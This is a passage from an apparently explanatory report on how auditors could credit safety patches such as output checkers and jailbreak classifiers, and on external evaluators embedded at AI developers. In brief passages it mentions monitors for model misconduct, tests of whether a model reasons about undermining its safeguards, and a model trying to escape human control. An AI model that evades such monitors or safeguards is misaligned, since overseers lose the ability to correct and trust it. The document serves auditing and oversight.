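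Testing the model alone isn't enough either. An AI agent consists of a model and the software around it, and Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that evaluators who test only the model may miss that software's effect (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). The auditor needs both the patch-off test and a test of the whole product to see what the patch contributes.

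A patch against deliberate attacks is better measured by how much work a successful attack takes than by its failure rate per attempt, which means little when attackers can keep trying. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* introduces an example safety case built on this idea. An imaginary developer hires people to try to get past its safeguards and records how much effort they need. The developer then uses a model of attackers' behaviour to estimate how far that effort would discourage misuse, and updates the estimate while the product is in use. The result depends heavily on assumptions about who the attackers are and how much time they have, but the safety case states those assumptions, so an auditor can challenge them.

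### Full, partial and no credit

The scheme below is this reference's own synthesis, and no standards body has adopted it. It uses three quantities. Let e be the error rate without the patch, m the number of errors with the patch as a share of the number without it, and s the share of real use that resembles the tests. The rate of wrong answers that the company may claim, per question asked, is

e × [s × m + (1 − s)]

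The auditor should give the patch credit where the tests apply, treat the rest of the traffic as unpatched, and use the upper confidence bounds for e and m, not the averages. If the model makes more errors in the untested traffic, that traffic needs its own value of e.

Suppose the pharmacy chatbot states a wrong dose in 5% of its answers, a checker lets a fifth of those wrong answers through, and the tests covered 70% of what customers ask.

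| Credit | When it applies | Rate the pharmacy may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Full (s = 1) | The patch passes all seven tests under every condition in the claim | 1% |
| Partial (s between 0 and 1) | It beats the baseline and the sham, but the tests cover only some uses | 2.2% |
| None (s = 0) | It loses to the baseline or the sham, nobody has measured m, or it can be off without the company noticing | 5% |

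If an auditor gives a patch no credit, the company can still keep it in the product, where it may well help, but can't use it to claim a lower error rate.

Auditors should apply the same tests to training fixes, with two changes. They should compare the model with its version before retraining instead of running the patch-off test, and replace the control test with a check on whether further training undoes the fix. Circuit breaking would have lost much of its credit on the second check, because training on Wikipedia quickly disabled it.

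Visual contrastive decoding gets no credit for reducing hallucinations in LLaVA-v1.5-7B, because it increased them. In Yin and colleagues' tests, the false Yes answers give an m of about 3.9 on one set of questions and 1.5 on another. The translation method that hides the source sentence could earn partial credit, because the design of the weakened run made a clear difference.

Retrieval for medical codes does much better against invented codes. It nearly eliminated them, so it earns at least partial credit for that failure. It could earn full credit if the hospital also checked every code against the current catalogue and blocked any that weren't listed. On this evidence, it earns no credit for preventing real codes from being assigned to the wrong term.

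Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks over 99% of attempts to use one reported technique. The public evidence justifies credit for that technique only. If the technique accounts for a tenth of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the formula gives e × (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9), a reduction of about 10%. Even this could be too generous, because attackers who find one technique blocked will turn to others, which lowers s. An auditor who could see Anthropic's unpublished tests of other techniques might be able to justify much more credit.

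### Wording a claim that rests on a patch

If the argument in a safety case relies on a patch, the claim has to make that visible. The pharmacy might write:

> In our own app, model version 4 with checker version 12 states a wrong dose in at most 2 of every 100 answers to English-language questions about medicines in our dose table of November 1, 2026. Without the checker, the figure is up to 7. The checker also withholds about 9 of every 100 correct answers. This claim expires on May 1, 2027, or when we change the model, the checker or the table, whichever comes first.

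The two error rates could come from a test of 1,000 questions in which the chatbot gave 12 wrong doses with the checker and 52 without it. The 95% upper bounds are about 1.9% and 6.5%, which the pharmacy rounded up.

Companies are most likely to leave out the second sentence. Buyers need it to judge how bad things will get if the checker fails, and therefore how much effort to spend on keeping it running. A product that goes from 2% to 60% without its checker depends on it far more than one that goes from 2% to 7%.

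The pharmacy's statement is true only if four claims hold: the model's own error rate is what the test found, the checker catches the stated share of that model's errors, the checker runs on every answer, and the app stops giving doses if the checker stops. Each claim needs its own evidence. Statistics can support the first two, while support for the other two comes from the software design, the logs and the deliberate shutdown in the control test. The safety case should also list known weaknesses, such as brand names missing from the dose table.

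AI developers are some way from writing claims like this for their most advanced models. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run that uses reinforcement learning on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, and says the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard to match because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

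Cotra (2026) is more pessimistic in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She writes that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. She is concerned with that extreme risk. Wrong doses and invented codes are much easier to define and count, so companies have less excuse for vague claims about them.

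### Who can run these tests?

A customer who uses a model over the internet can measure false alarms and some errors, but usually can't switch off the developer's classifier or see who has permission to change it. Doing either requires access from inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the related argument that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself. For example, they can depend on whether a company's monitoring covers every place the model runs.

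In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove information in certain categories, and it decides what falls into those categories. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says outside evaluators need expertise and independence, which rules out holding shares in the company they evaluate.

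The first results show how much the right to redact matters. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers who can't see it can't check whether they would have interpreted it as METR did.

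The earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was done under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only the company's own report. In the later review, deeper access gave METR better evidence but left it less able to share that evidence.

OpenAI announced its own arrangement in November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Two of the planned assessments come close to auditing a patch. METR has a preliminary agreement to assess OpenAI's monitors, which watch a model for misconduct, and has already helped stress-test them. Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI would detect a model's reasoning about undermining its safeguards. According to Apollo Research's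 *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the terms. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models and can read safety case documents and many records of earlier tests. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and approves the staff Transluce sends. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But Transluce can report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report.

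OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access", and critics say the company has not delivered it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators have very narrow scopes and that none can read internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

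Talking to employees matters especially for the control test, because the people who run a system know which safeguards their colleagues routinely switch off. But under terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. An auditor should treat a refusal about a safeguard as a reason to withhold credit for that safeguard. Mowshowitz also observes that Goodfire's role looks more like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

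None of this yet helps a hospital or law firm that wants to know how often a product gives false answers. OpenAI's first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, and METR's first report on Anthropic concerned the speed of research. Developers also still decide whether to grant access. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. Buyers of ordinary products will probably have to write the patch-off test and the access it requires into their contracts.

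### Objections to the scheme

Strict rules about credit could discourage companies from making quick repairs. Suppose a company can add a checker in two days but needs three months to retrain its model. If an auditor gives the checker no credit until the company has run every test, the company has one less reason to add it. Without the checker, users face the original error rate until the retraining is done.

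Fixing a safeguard quickly gives attackers less time to exploit each weakness. Suppose attackers need 40 hours to find each way past a safeguard. If the developer blocks each one in 8 hours, attackers have a working method for 8 of every 48 hours, or 17% of the time. If every repair requires 400 hours of retraining and testing, they have one 91% of the time. A slow repair would have to be far more thorough to make up for that.

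An auditor could reasonably give provisional credit for a short period. The company could claim a reduction after a small test on fresh questions, with a wide margin for error, and would lose the credit after perhaps 60 days unless it completed the other tests. If the checker catches all of the errors in a sample of 300 made by the model itself, that already limits its miss rate to about 1%, which is enough for many products.

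But if an auditor gives patches generous credit, a company gains nothing by retraining its model once a checker has brought the claimed error rate below the limit. The model may then get worse from one version to the next, with the decline hidden until the checker fails or a customer runs the model without it. Publishing the patch-off error rate makes such a decline visible. An auditor could also set a limit for that rate, so that no patch can make up for a model that exceeds it. The right limit depends on the harm an error could do, so it should be lower for a model that recommends drug doses, where an error could kill someone, than for one that recommends films.

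The most serious difficulty is that LOPA's numbers come from equipment such as valves, which face much the same demand each time and wear out in ways engineers roughly understand. A checker instead fails on particular kinds of input, and may fail on them every time, so its miss rate depends on what people ask. Suppose a checker misses 5% of errors in English and 40% in other languages. If other languages grow from 10% to 30% of the errors, the overall miss rate rises from 8.5% to 15.5%, even though the checker hasn't changed.

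Even in chemical plants, LOPA gives only an order-of-magnitude estimate, and only if analysts follow the method's rules, according to Process Improvement Institute's *Lesson from Applying LOPA throughout the Process LifeCycle*. The same paper says the qualitative judgment of an experienced team is the best way to assess most scenarios.

For patches, this is a reason to report miss rates separately for each language, subject and type of user, and to watch for changes in the mix. It is also a reason not to multiply the miss rates of several checkers unless someone has tested them together. Unlike a plant operator estimating the risk of explosions, a company can correct its numbers for ordinary errors by regularly grading a random sample of live answers. Attackers choose inputs to find weak spots, so for misuse an auditor should rely more on how much effort skilled testers needed to defeat the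 patch than on any failure rate.
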